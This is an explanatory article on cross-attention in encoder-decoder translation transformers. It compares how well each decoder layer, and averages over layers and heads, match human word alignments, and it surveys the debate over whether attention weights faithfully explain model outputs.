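# Attention in encoder-decoder transformers: which layers best track input relevance, and when averaging layers and heads helps

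## Cross-attention, and what it means for it to be faithful

An encoder-decoder transformer is a neural network that turns one sequence into another, such as a German sentence into an English one or a speech recording into text. One stack of layers, the encoder, reads the whole input. A second stack, the decoder, writes the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the cross-attention component in every decoder layer assigns a weight to each input position. These weights are easy to extract, and when plotted they often pair words with their translations. Researchers and engineers have therefore used them to work out which parts of an input produced a given output word, whether to align a translation with its source or to find the cause of an error.

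Cross-attention weights may not reflect what the output depended on. A model also has many sets of these weights, because it has several decoder layers and each layer computes several sets in parallel. Anyone who wants one number per input word has to pick one set or average over several.

The encoder-decoder transformer dates from 2017. Most chatbots in 2026 use a later, decoder-only variant, but encoder-decoder models are still used for translation, speech recognition and summarisation.

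### How the input reaches the output

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for tasks such as machine translation, with six encoder layers and six decoder layers. Each input token enters the encoder as a vector of 512 numbers. In every encoder layer, self-attention lets each position take in information from all the others, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each position's vector separately. After six layers, the vector at position 3 still corresponds to the third token, but it also contains a good deal of information about the surrounding tokens.

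A decoder layer has one more component than an encoder layer. Its self-attention covers only the tokens the decoder has already produced, because a mask hides the later ones. Cross-attention then retrieves information from the encoder's output, and a feed-forward network follows. A residual connection around each component adds the component's output to its input instead of replacing the input, and the layer then rescales the sum. Information that an early layer retrieved from the encoder can therefore persist through to the last layer, and later layers need not retrieve it again. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

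Cross-attention works with three kinds of vector, each of which comes from a learned linear map. The decoder supplies one query per output position, and the encoder's output supplies one key and one value per input position. With the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, and the keys and values as the rows of K and V, the computation is

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV.$$

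The entry of $QK^{\top}$ in row i and column j is the dot product of query i and key j, which measures how well they match. Dividing these scores by $\sqrt{d}$, where d is the number of entries in each key, helps keep them on the same scale whatever the value of d (Chedid, 2026, *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*). The softmax then turns each row into positive numbers that sum to one.

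Each row of A corresponds to one decoder step, when the decoder has just read one token (the decoder input token) and is about to predict the next (the decoder output token). If the input has three words and the row is 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, the result for that step is 0.7 times the first value vector plus 0.2 times the second plus 0.1 times the third. The row sets only the proportions, so a large weight on a value vector with a very small norm adds little.

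Each layer runs this computation in eight parallel heads, each with its own learned maps and keys of length 64. The layer then joins the eight results end to end and mixes them with one more matrix. Vaswani and colleagues wanted separate heads so that the model could attend to different kinds of information at different positions. They observed that averaging within a single head inhibits this.

### Forty-eight matrices and their averages

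Six decoder layers with eight heads each give 48 cross-attention matrices for every translated sentence, all of the same shape. "The attention" of such a model could mean any one of them, or an average. Write $A^{(l,h)}$ for the matrix of head h in layer l, and let C be whatever set of (layer, head) pairs an analyst chooses. The average is

$$\bar{A}_C = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(l,h)\in C} A^{(l,h)}.$$

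When we use a single head, C has one member. In head averaging, C contains all the heads of one layer. In layer averaging, it contains all the heads of several layers, often all six. With 48 matrices, there are more than 280 trillion possible choices of C, though in practice people consider a handful.

An average of attention matrices looks like an attention matrix because its rows still sum to one, but no part of the model computes it, and it can behave unlike any of the matrices averaged. If one head gives three input words weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The middle word now has the highest weight, although it did not in either head. Averaging can help when many heads track the same word and their errors differ, because the errors partly cancel. When only a few heads track the word, the others dilute their signal.

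*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) tested attention in recurrent networks, an older design with a single attention mechanism, but left it out of its transformer tests because transformers offer no single way to convert attention into a score per word. Other studies average over all layers and heads. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why language models produce a word after an instruction to avoid it, reports weights averaged over heads and then over layers. In the setting where most failures occurred, the mean weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. This average could hide differences in a few heads, and the paper cautions that attention weights are a "routing" signal and don't directly indicate what information a model uses.

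### Faithfulness, plausibility and the yardsticks for them

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model's output depended on, and plausible if it agrees with what people expect, regardless of what the model did. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a system trained on human-written reasons to explain a model's decisions. Its explanations may be convincing, but they are not guaranteed to have any connection to how the model reached those decisions. The paper calls it dangerous to conflate the two properties, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when there are legal consequences.

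In translation, the source words that influenced a model's choice can differ from those a bilingual reader would match to the output, even in ordinary sentences. German *Schloss* means both "castle" and "lock". If *König* (king) elsewhere in the sentence made a model more likely to choose "castle", a faithful account has to assign some relevance to *König*, although a bilingual reader would pair "castle" only with *Schloss*.

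That reader's judgment is the basis of the first yardstick, human word alignment. Annotators go through a sentence and its translation and mark which words correspond, as a sure link where the match is clear and as a merely possible one where it is debatable. To compare a model with them, researchers usually feed the decoder the reference translation word by word, regardless of what it would have written itself, and link each output word to the input word with the highest weight. Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, gives the standard score, the alignment error rate. With L for the extracted links, S for the sure ones and P for the possible ones (which include the sure ones), it is

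$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|L\cap S| + |L\cap P|}{|L| + |S|}.$$

When *Haus am See* is translated as "house by the lake", the sure links are *Haus*–house, *am*–by and *See*–lake. The link *am*–the is possible because *am* contracts *an dem*, "by the". If a model's weights yield the three sure links and also, wrongly, *See*–the, then L has four members, of which three are sure and the same three are possible, and the error rate is 1 − (3 + 3)/(4 + 3), or about 14%. If the model had linked "the" to *am* instead, the rate would have been 1 − (3 + 4)/(4 + 3) = 0. Leaving "the" unlinked also gives 0, so a possible link adds no error whether it is included or omitted.

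The alignment error rate measures plausibility. Its advantage is a fixed, human-made target, but it discards everything in a row except the largest weight. This is unavoidable because, as Li points out, annotators cannot be asked for exact fractional weights. More importantly, a mismatch with the human links is not necessarily a fault in the explanation. Li describes a 2017 comparison by Ghader and Monz on a recurrent translation model. Attention agreed with human links less for verbs than for nouns, yet the model translated the verbs more accurately on average, apparently because it was using more of the sentence than the matching verb. Li also cites later work on a transformer by Ferrando and Costa-jussà, who found that the source sentence matters little when the decoder is in the middle of a set phrase such as "ladies and gentlemen", so there may be no input word that the weights should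 single out at such a step.

Attribution methods aim directly at faithfulness by scoring each input word according to its effect on the output. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) sorts them into three families. Let $f$ be the model's score for one output token and $x_i$ the vector of input word $i$.

- Gradient methods start from the derivative of f with respect to $x_i$. Its length measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in the word. Its dot product with $x_i$ estimates what the word actually contributed. Because gradients can shrink to almost nothing in a well-trained model even for inputs that matter, a refinement known as integrated gradients averages them over a series of steps from a neutral baseline, such as all zeros, to the real input.
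- Propagation methods take the output score and share it out backwards, layer by layer, under fixed rules, until all of it rests on the input words.
- Perturbation methods remove or blank out a word and record the change, $f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = 0)$. An input of n words needs n + 1 runs of the model.

Repeating any of these for every output token produces a saliency map, a table with the same shape as an attention matrix, so the two are easy to compare. The map has the advantage that it generally accounts for the whole computation from input word to output score, including the encoder, whereas an attention weight describes one point in the middle.

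It is harder to say what a match between attention and an attribution method proves. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every such method rests on assumptions, for example about what it means for a word to be absent. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Madsen and colleagues conclude that neither a correlation between attention and another measure nor the lack of one is evidence about faithfulness, because the other measure may itself be unfaithful. That is perhaps too severe if several methods with different assumptions all agree with the same layer, but the objection holds when a single method is the reference.

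Deletion tests don't need a reference map. The experimenter removes the words that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the model does worse than it does after random words are removed. But sentences with missing words are unlike the training data, so performance may fall merely because the input is unfamiliar. Retraining the model on the damaged data can address this, but redundant words then cause another problem. In a review that reads "The movie is great. I really liked it", the model can learn to do without "great", which makes a correct explanation look wrong. Madsen and colleagues therefore recompute the ranking after each round of deletion. Across eight datasets and two kinds of classifier, they found no measure that was consistently the most faithful; the results depended on both the model and the task. Their procedure requires a lot of computation for large models, and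 the retrained model is no longer quite the one whose behaviour needed explaining.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Most of the debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions took place in 2019 and 2020, and it mostly concerned recurrent text classifiers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often had no correlation with gradient-based importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. They reasoned that if two incompatible sets of weights lead to the same prediction, neither can be the reason for it. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest weight to zero and rescaled the rest, and the predicted class stayed the same in more than four cases out of five. They also removed items one by one, in order of importance, until the class changed. For ten of their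 16 models with encoders, ranking items by gradients required fewer removals than ranking them by attention on over half of the test examples. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the existence of another explanation does not make the first one false, and that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights by hand, separately for each text, instead of finding a model that would produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such models, they got similar predictions from different weights, though the weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. The new weights were also less informative. Used as fixed word weights in a simpler classifier of film reviews, they gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.700, compared with 0.905 for the ordinary weights and 0.863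 for equal weights. Bastings and Filippova granted that attention is worth studying but asked why a developer who wants to know which inputs mattered should use it, when saliency methods exist for that purpose. For translation, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tried three ways of moving the weight away from the most attended word. At least one of them left the output unchanged for 68% of function words, such as "the" and "of", but only 21% of content words.

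Those two percentages suggest why the findings on classifiers do not settle whether cross-attention is faithful. In one of Moradi and colleagues' examples, the model still translated *verfügbar* as "accessible" with no weight on that word. They tried only three alternative weightings, so the true share of such cases must be at least as high as they report, but for most content words none of the three kept the output the same. A two-way classifier reduces a film review of some 179 tokens to a single number, and many different weightings will produce the same number, whereas a translation model has to choose each word from tens of thousands. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, questioned the focus on tasks with a single input text for a related reason, that attention matters far less in those tasks. Random weights barely hurt a text classifier,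 while equal weights make a translation model substantially worse. Wiegreffe and Pinter had set aside two of their news datasets because equal weights did nearly as well as learned ones, and they left sequence-to-sequence models to future work.

Moradi and colleagues worked with a recurrent model, which had one attention mechanism. In an encoder-decoder transformer, the input can reach the decoder only through cross-attention, so the 48 heads together must carry all the information from the input that affects the output. It remains unclear which heads carry that information at a given step, and whether the attention weights show this.

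One concern about attention in classifiers also applies to cross-attention. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) pointed out that an attention weight applies to the encoder's contextual representation of a word, and that training a classifier does not require the encoder to preserve information about the word itself. Training for translation puts more pressure on the encoder to preserve this information, because the decoder has to translate each word, but the information may end up at other positions.

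### Why the last layer looks like the natural choice

People who use only the last decoder layer usually do so for two reasons. First, it is nearest the output, so little computation remains between its attention weights and the predicted token. Second, its queries carry the most context, because the decoder's vector has already passed through five full layers, so the query can be specific to the token about to be predicted.

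Both reasons are hypotheses, and the architecture gives grounds to doubt them. The residual connection can carry what layer 3 retrieved from the input to the output without passing through layer 6's attention, so layer 6's weights may fall on unimportant words. A context-rich query may also match whatever information is still missing at that stage, which need not be the word being translated. A first test is to compare each layer's attention with human word alignments. In the six-layer model that Li cites, layer 5 matches them best, rather than the last layer.

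## Word alignment in translation: the last layer but one beats the last

In *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019) wanted a model that could translate and align words at the same time, so that, for example, a hyperlink on a web page would land on the right words of the translation. Before training one, they measured how well the attention in each decoder layer of a standard translation model agreed with human word alignments.

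Their models had six encoder layers, six decoder layers and eight heads per layer. The training data came to 1.9 million sentence pairs for German–English, 1.1 million for English–French and 0.4 million for Romanian–English, and the hand-aligned test sets to 508, 447 and 248 pairs. Within each decoder layer they averaged the eight heads' matrices and extracted links in the usual way, from the highest weight in each row. Where a word consisted of several tokens, a link from any one of them counted for the whole word. These are the resulting alignment error rates, in per cent:

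| Language pair | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 90.0 | 91.0 | 94.5 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 56.3 | 55.8 |
| Romanian–English | 92.9 | 93.6 | 92.0 | 37.5 | 33.4 | 48.4 | 38.6 |
| English–French | 80.7 | 81.7 | 73.4 | 20.5 | 17.0 | 37.9 | 23.2 |

Layer 5 is best for all three language pairs, and layer 6 is between 15 and 24 points worse. The average over all layers beats layer 6 each time, though for German by only half a point, and it loses to both layer 4 and layer 5 each time. Someone who had been using the last layer would have gained from averaging, but would have gained a good deal more by moving down one layer. (The paper calls layer 5's result the "layer average baseline", meaning an average over the heads within that layer.)

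Even layer 5 is mediocre at aligning words. GIZA++, a statistical alignment program that predates neural translation, had error rates of 18.9, 27.0 and 5.5 on the same test sets, with its alignments from both translation directions combined.

Garg and colleagues suggest that the first layers build a good representation of the translation so far, which the higher layers use to retrieve the relevant content from the encoder. They suggest that the last layer then derives its own representation from the aligned content that layer 5 has retrieved. This fits the architecture, since the residual connection carries layer 5's output to layer 6, but they did not test it. They could have switched off layer 5's cross-attention to see whether layer 6 retrieved the aligned content instead, or examined which tokens layer 6 attends to in place of the aligned ones.

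Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) provide some indirect support in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*. They followed a German–English model through training and found that layer 6's alignment with the word about to be predicted got worse towards the end. They hypothesise that layer 5 was by then finding the right source word, so layer 6 could collect other information. They also found that the early layers tend to align with the word just written, which would explain those layers' very poor scores better than the idea that they are not yet attending to the source.

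### How an average picks the wrong word

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that A is the correct source word and that the early layers favour a rival, B:

| | Weight on A | Weight on B | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 to 3, each | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Layers 4 and 5, each | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Layer 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average of all six | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

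The average for A is (3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.8 + 0.4)/6 = 0.38, and for B it is (3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 + 0.4)/6 = 0.50. B has the higher average even though layers 4 and 5 each give A eight times as much weight as B.

B wins only because the three early layers all put most of their weight on the same wrong word. If each had put its 0.8 on a different wrong word, none of those words could have averaged more than 0.27, and A would have won. Early layers with nearly even weights would also do little harm, because they would add about the same amount to every word. This probably explains the average's uneven results in the table. For Romanian it came within about one point of layer 4, even though half the layers in it were almost always wrong, but for German it was nearly 15 points worse than layer 4.

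The error rate from averaging all the cross-attention also varies a lot between models. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, tested this average in a model with only three decoder layers, on the German–English test set that Garg and colleagues later reused. Their error rate was 66.5%, and in the sentence they plotted, most of the weight fell on the final punctuation mark. Chen and colleagues trained six-layer models on nearly the same data and got 40.9% from the all-layer average. Their last layer but one gave 33.3%, close to Garg and colleagues' 32.6%. It beat the average in all six translation directions that Chen and colleagues tried, by between 0.4 points (English to Romanian) and 14.3 points (English to German).

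### Training one head to align

Having found the best layer, Garg and colleagues used its alignments as training labels. They picked one head in the last layer but one, arbitrarily, and added a second term to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_t + \lambda \mathcal{L}_a, \qquad \mathcal{L}_a = -\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{j=1}^{J} G_{ij}\log A_{ij}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the usual translation loss, A is the chosen head's attention matrix, and I and J are the numbers of output and input tokens. G holds the labels. If output token i is linked to two input tokens, each gets 0.5. The second term is small when the head puts its weight on the linked input tokens. Setting λ to 0.05 worked best.

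For German–English, this lowered the error rate from 32.6% to 25.4%. Letting the head attend to the whole translation, including the word being aligned, lowered the rate to 20.2%. That required two passes through the decoder, one with the usual mask for translating and one without it for aligning. Training on labels from GIZA++ instead of the model's own lowered the rate to 16.0%, below that of GIZA++ itself. The other two language pairs showed the same pattern, ending at 23.1% for Romanian and 4.6% for French.

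This is a good way to build an aligner, but the resulting weights are weaker evidence about how the model translates. Garg and colleagues supervised only one head so that the model could still rely on the others, and translation quality hardly changed. A head can therefore learn to match the labels while the model gets its information elsewhere. Weights from the two-pass version are even weaker evidence, because in the second pass the head has access to words that the model had not yet generated when it predicted each word.

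### Larger and deeper models

The rule did not hold for the larger model in the same paper, which had 213 million parameters instead of 60 million, had 16 heads per layer, and was trained on 5.2 million German–English sentence pairs. The baseline, by the paper's definition, was again the average across heads in the last layer but one. Its alignment error rate was 66.8% from German to English and 66.5% in the other direction, roughly twice that of the smaller model, although the larger model translated well.

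Garg and colleagues give no layer-by-layer results for this model, so another layer may have aligned much better. For English to German, the error rate was lowest, at 42.7%, in the fifth pass through the training data, and then rose. They suggest taking alignments from an earlier stage of training, but do not explain why further training makes them worse. The weak alignments still served as labels, because the few links on which both translation directions agreed were nearly all correct (94.2%). Training one head on these labels cut the German-to-English error rate from 66.8% to 31.1%.

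Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, provide the layer-by-layer results that are missing here, though for other models. They trained models with one to six layers for Chinese–English and German–English and scored every layer of each. The error rates for the models with more than one layer were:

| Number of layers | Chinese–English: best layer | Last but one | Last | German–English: best layer | Last but one | Last |
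|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.8 (layer 1) | 47.8 | 77.4 | 45.4 (layer 1) | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| 3 | 48.4 (layer 2) | 48.4 | 84.9 | 46.7 (layer 2) | 46.7 | 91.0 |
| 4 | 49.3 (layer 2) | 52.8 | 90.1 | 47.8 (layer 2) | 49.5 | 91.7 |
| 5 | 49.8 (layer 3) | 77.6 | 92.4 | 50.1 (layer 3) | 67.1 | 93.2 |
| 6 | 45.2 (layer 3) | 86.9 | 92.1 | 54.0 (layer 4) | 82.4 | 94.0 |

The last layer is the worst in all ten models, which is strong evidence against using it. The evidence for using the last layer but one is weaker, since it is the best layer only in the models with two or three layers. It is a close second in those with four and nearly as bad as the last in those with six. Training data size does not explain the difference from Garg and colleagues' smaller models, since the Chinese–English models were trained on only 1.8 million sentence pairs. A safer rule would be to avoid the last layer and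 test the middle ones.

Testing which layer aligns best usually requires human alignments. Chen and colleagues note that Garg and colleagues chose layer 5 by its score on the test set itself, which makes 32.6% slightly optimistic as an estimate for new text. Chen and colleagues propose a way to choose without labels. They train one model for each translation direction, extract alignments from all six layers of both, and compare every layer of one with every layer of the other. They then use the pair of layers that disagrees least. When they tried this with a variant that reads the weights one step later, the method selected the same layers as the human alignments did.

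In practice, people have often simply adopted the rule. According to OpenNMT's *FAQ (Legacy version)*, the translation toolkit averages the heads of the "second to last" decoder layer by default. Its developers chose this setting by experiment and describe it as different from the "penultimate" layer in Garg and colleagues' paper, although the two phrases mean the same thing. Another toolkit, Eole, uses the same wording in its documentation page *Can I get word alignments while translating?* Users of either toolkit may want to check the layer's actual number.

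### Prediction difference and gradient saliency

Li and colleagues concluded that attention may almost fail to capture word alignment in multi-layer models, and proposed prediction difference instead. This perturbation method blanks out one source word at a time and links each output word to the source word whose removal lowers the output word's probability most. In the six-layer models, prediction difference had an error rate of 41.8% for Chinese–English and 42.8% for German–English, against 45.2% and 54.0% for the best attention layer. FastAlign, a statistical program, did better than both, with 36.6% and 26.6%.

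Part of the remaining error seems to come from how error is measured. Li and colleagues applied the same deletion test to the earlier words of the translation, to separate output words that depended mostly on the source from those that depended mostly on what the model had already written. About 30% were of the second kind, many of them function words such as "a", which may have no matching source word. For Chinese–English, prediction difference had an error rate of 63.3% on these words and 33.0% on the rest. Making the model follow a reference translation also affects the results. When Li and colleagues hand-aligned 200 of the model's own translations instead, prediction difference had an error rate of 20.4% and FastAlign 25.2%, whereas FastAlign had the lower error rate on the reference translations.

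Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, add an argument against using attention for alignment that applies to any layer. A model computes its attention weights before it selects an output word. If two translations are possible at some step and correspond to different source words, both get the same row of weights. A gradient or a prediction difference is computed for a particular output word, so it can identify a different source word for each translation.

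Their method multiplies the gradient for each source word by the word's vector. On its own, this did very badly in a transformer, with an error rate of 77.7% for German to English. They then repeated the calculation 30 times with random noise added to the word vectors and averaged the results, which lowered the rate to 36.4%, compared with 53.4% for attention. The improvement over attention was similar for English to French (29.7% against 48.1%) and smaller for Romanian to English (41.2% against 51.6%).

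But the attention in that comparison came from the last layer, averaged over heads. Chen and colleagues repeated it with the last layer but one, using the same model configuration and test sets:

| Method | German to English | English to German | French to English | English to French | Romanian to English | English to Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer but one | 33.3 | 36.5 | 27.5 | 23.6 | 33.6 | 35.1 |
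| Attention, average of all layers | 40.9 | 50.8 | 32.4 | 29.8 | 37.5 | 35.5 |
| Ding and colleagues' saliency | 36.4 | 43.0 | 25.9 | 29.7 | 41.2 | 41.4 |
| Prediction difference | 38.1 | 44.8 | 32.4 | 31.1 | 40.2 | 40.8 |

With a better layer, attention beats saliency in five of the six directions and prediction difference in all six, with a fraction of the computation. Much of attention's apparent weakness came from a poor choice of layer. For alignment itself, that choice now matters somewhat less in practice because there are dedicated word aligners such as *TransAlign* (2025), which is made by fine-tuning the encoder of a translation model.

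The alignment error rate measures plausibility, so these results don't show that layer 5 is a more faithful explanation than saliency. Ding and colleagues themselves advised against using word alignment to benchmark saliency methods because it is too ambiguous, and suggested tasks with a clear right answer, such as subject–verb agreement. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that attention correlates with word alignments but doesn't reproduce them faithfully.

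Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, tried to measure faithfulness directly. They trained a small separate model to predict the translation model's next word from only the words that an explanation method ranked highest. Better predictions imply that the method found more of the relevant context. They scored the predictions by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates left for each word, so lower is better. On a large Chinese–English dataset, the perplexity was 7.7 for prediction difference, 16.5 for the size of the gradient and 27.3 for attention. Alignment error rate, which measures disagreement with human alignments, put the last two in the opposite order, at 49.3% for the gradient and 42.1% for attention. The study did not compare decoder layers, so it leaves open whether the layer that best matches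 human alignments also best predicts what the model will write.

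## Early layers follow the word just written, late layers the word to come

In a Hugging Face post titled *Helsinki-NLP model cross attention alignment problem, inconsistent result with paper!*, a user of the University of Helsinki's Marian translation models described running "She sees the small elephant." and its German translation through a six-layer model and plotting every cross-attention head. The first two layers (numbered 0 and 1) paired the words best, and an English–Chinese model gave the same result. This contradicted the rule of Garg and colleagues, in whose models the first two layers had aligned almost nothing correctly. A blog post, *Practical word alignment using off-the-shelf translation LLMs* (2024), describes something similar in Meta's NLLB-200 model, where some heads in layer 0 pair "light" with French *lumière*.

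This is probably because the plots label their rows differently. At each step the decoder has just read one word and is about to predict the next, so a row of attention weights could be labeled with either word. Garg and colleagues used the word about to be predicted. The user's code, which also appears in the instructions for the plotting tool BertViz, uses the word just read. If early layers attend to the source of the word just read and late layers to the source of the word to come, the early layers will look accurate in the user's plot and the late ones will look wrong.

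This is an inference from the code, but other details are consistent with it. According to Hugging Face's *MarianMT* page, these models start decoding from a padding token, which the user's code leaves out. The plots therefore have no row for the step where the decoder is about to predict the first word, *Sie*. The user also noticed that most of the visible attention in the later layers came from the end-of-sentence marker. Translation stops once the decoder produces that marker, so the decoder would not normally read it as input, and its row is probably meaningless.

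Tiedemann and Thottingal (2020) indicate in *OPUS-MT* that they trained most of the Helsinki group's models with guided alignment, which, like Garg and colleagues' method, teaches the attention to match word alignments from another program. The option list in Marian's *Fast Neural Machine Translation in C++* gives the last decoder layer as the default place for this. If the user's models had this training, their last layer should contain at least one head that aligns well with the word about to be predicted, and the plots would have shown that head's alignment one row out of place. Adding the padding token at the front and labelling each row with the next word would test this explanation.

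### Reading the weights one step later

Chen and colleagues used the same ambiguity to extract better alignments. Let $W^{(l)}_{i,j}$ be the attention weight on source token j at step i, averaged over the heads of layer l. At step i, the decoder input token is $y_{i-1}$ and the decoder output token is $y_i$. The usual score for pairing $y_i$ with source token $x_j$, and the shifted score that Chen and colleagues proposed, are

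$$S^{\text{usual}}_{i,j} = W^{(l)}_{i,j}, \qquad S^{\text{shifted}}_{i,j} = W^{(l)}_{i+1,j}.$$

Both rules then link each target token to the source token with the highest score. They use the same model and weights, but the shifted rule takes the row for $y_i$ from the step after the decoder has read it.

Marian's *Documentation* prints a set of attention weights that shows the difference. The input is "now everyone knows" and the output is *jetzt weiß jeder* (literally "now knows everyone"). With the end marker, each has four tokens:

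| Step | Just read | To predict | now | everyone | knows | end marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | *jetzt* | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 2 | *jetzt* | *weiß* | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| 3 | *weiß* | *jeder* | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 4 | *jeder* | end marker | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

The usual rule correctly pairs *jetzt* (row 1) with "now", *weiß* (row 2) with "knows", and *jeder* (row 3) with "everyone". The shifted rule uses the next row for each word, so it pairs *jetzt* with "knows", *weiß* with "everyone", and *jeder* with the end marker. All three of those links are wrong because these weights follow the word to come.

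In a layer that follows the word just read, row 2 would instead peak on "now", row 3 on "knows" and row 4 on "everyone". The shifted rule would align every word correctly, while the usual rule would pair *weiß* with "now" and *jeder* with "knows". A layer can therefore track the source perfectly and still have a very high alignment error rate under the usual rule.

Chen and colleagues had two reasons to expect the shift to help. First, the decoder's vector in the lower layers should still mostly represent the word it has just read, since little computation has taken place. Second, the decoder has read $y_i$ by step i + 1, which addresses Ding and colleagues' objection that attention weights cannot depend on the word the model picks. Garg and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Peter and colleagues that already used this second idea by feeding the current target word into the attention module.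 It improved alignment but required changing the model.

### What the shift does to the error rates

These are the shifted alignment error rates for each decoder layer of Chen and colleagues' German–English models, in per cent:

| Direction | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 31.5 | 22.7 | 20.9 | 55.7 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| English to German | 27.4 | 31.3 | 25.7 | 68.5 | 83.4 | 85.1 |

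Layers 1 to 3 now align well and layers 5 and 6 hardly at all, roughly the reverse of the pattern under the usual rule. Layer 3 is the best in both directions, and Chen and colleagues found the same for their other language pairs. From German to English, its error rate is 20.9%, compared with 33.3% for the second-to-last layer under the usual rule. Both figures come from a single run of the same model.

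Most users of word alignments merge the links from the two translation directions, a step known as symmetrisation. The method here, grow-diagonal, starts from the links that both directions share and adds neighbouring links that only one of them has. The error rates after merging are:

| Method | German–English | French–English | Romanian–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule, last layer but one | 28.1 | 16.0 | 30.9 |
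| Usual rule, average of all layers | 39.8 | 21.2 | 32.7 |
| Shifted rule, layer 3 | 17.9 | 6.6 | 23.9 |
| Shifted rule, average of all layers | 45.5 | 55.1 | 65.3 |
| Ding and colleagues' saliency | 29.0 | 15.3 | 32.7 |
| GIZA++ | 17.8 | 6.1 | 26.0 |

Shifted attention from layer 3 beats the usual rule by 7 to 10 points and the gradient method by 9 to 11, and roughly matches GIZA++. It did slightly worse on Chinese–English, a more distant pair, with an error rate of 20.2% against 18.5% for GIZA++ and 28.9% for the usual rule. These results suggest that transformers can produce useful word alignments without guided alignment, at least for models of this size, although the Marian documentation, last updated in January 2020, calls it mandatory.

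Better alignments also helped in dictionary-guided translation, where a user specifies how certain source words must be translated. After each step, the software checks whether the newest output word aligns with one of those source words and, if so, replaces it with the required translation. Chen and colleagues measured the result in BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation. From German to English, the score was 32.3 without a dictionary, 33.7 with alignments from the usual rule and 34.3 with shifted alignments. From English to German, the shift raised the score only from 26.5 to 26.8, which was not statistically significant. The dictionary entries came from the human alignments of the test set itself, so the total gains are probably larger than a real glossary would give.

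Chen and colleagues then used the merged alignments from the shifted rule as labels to train a second method. They froze the translation model and added a small attention module at layer 3, with its own query and key maps, to align the word just read. The module adds 1.4% to the parameters. It lowered the error rates to 15.4%, 4.7% and 21.2% for the three language pairs, below GIZA++ in each case, and raised the BLEU scores in the dictionary task to 34.8 and 28.0. Unlike Garg and colleagues' best aligner, it needs only the words written so far, so it can run during translation. But the translation model doesn't use the module's attention weights, so they are not evidence of how it translates.

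### Why averaging all layers fails under either rule

Averaging all the layers raises the shifted rule's error from 17.9% to 45.5% for German–English and from 6.6% to 55.1% for French–English. The usual rule's error rises less, from 28.1% to 39.8% for German–English. In both cases the average mixes attention for two different words, because at each step the early layers mostly point to the source of the word just written and the late layers to the source of the next word.

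We can see the effect by averaging the Marian weights above, which follow the word to come, with an invented early layer that follows the word just read. Suppose that the early layer has equally sharp weights for each word but one step later, so that its row at step 2 is the late layer's row from step 1, and so on. The averages are:

| Step | Just read | To predict | now | everyone | knows | end marker |
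|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | *jetzt* | *weiß* | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 3 | *weiß* | *jeder* | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| 4 | *jeder* | end marker | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

The top two weights in each row are now nearly equal. At step 2 the highest weight falls on the source of the word just read, and at steps 3 and 4 it falls on the source of the next token. The usual rule therefore gets *weiß* wrong and *jeder* right. The shifted rule gets *jetzt* right but *weiß* and *jeder* wrong. Neither layer is wrong on its own, and averaging in more layers of the same two kinds would not help.

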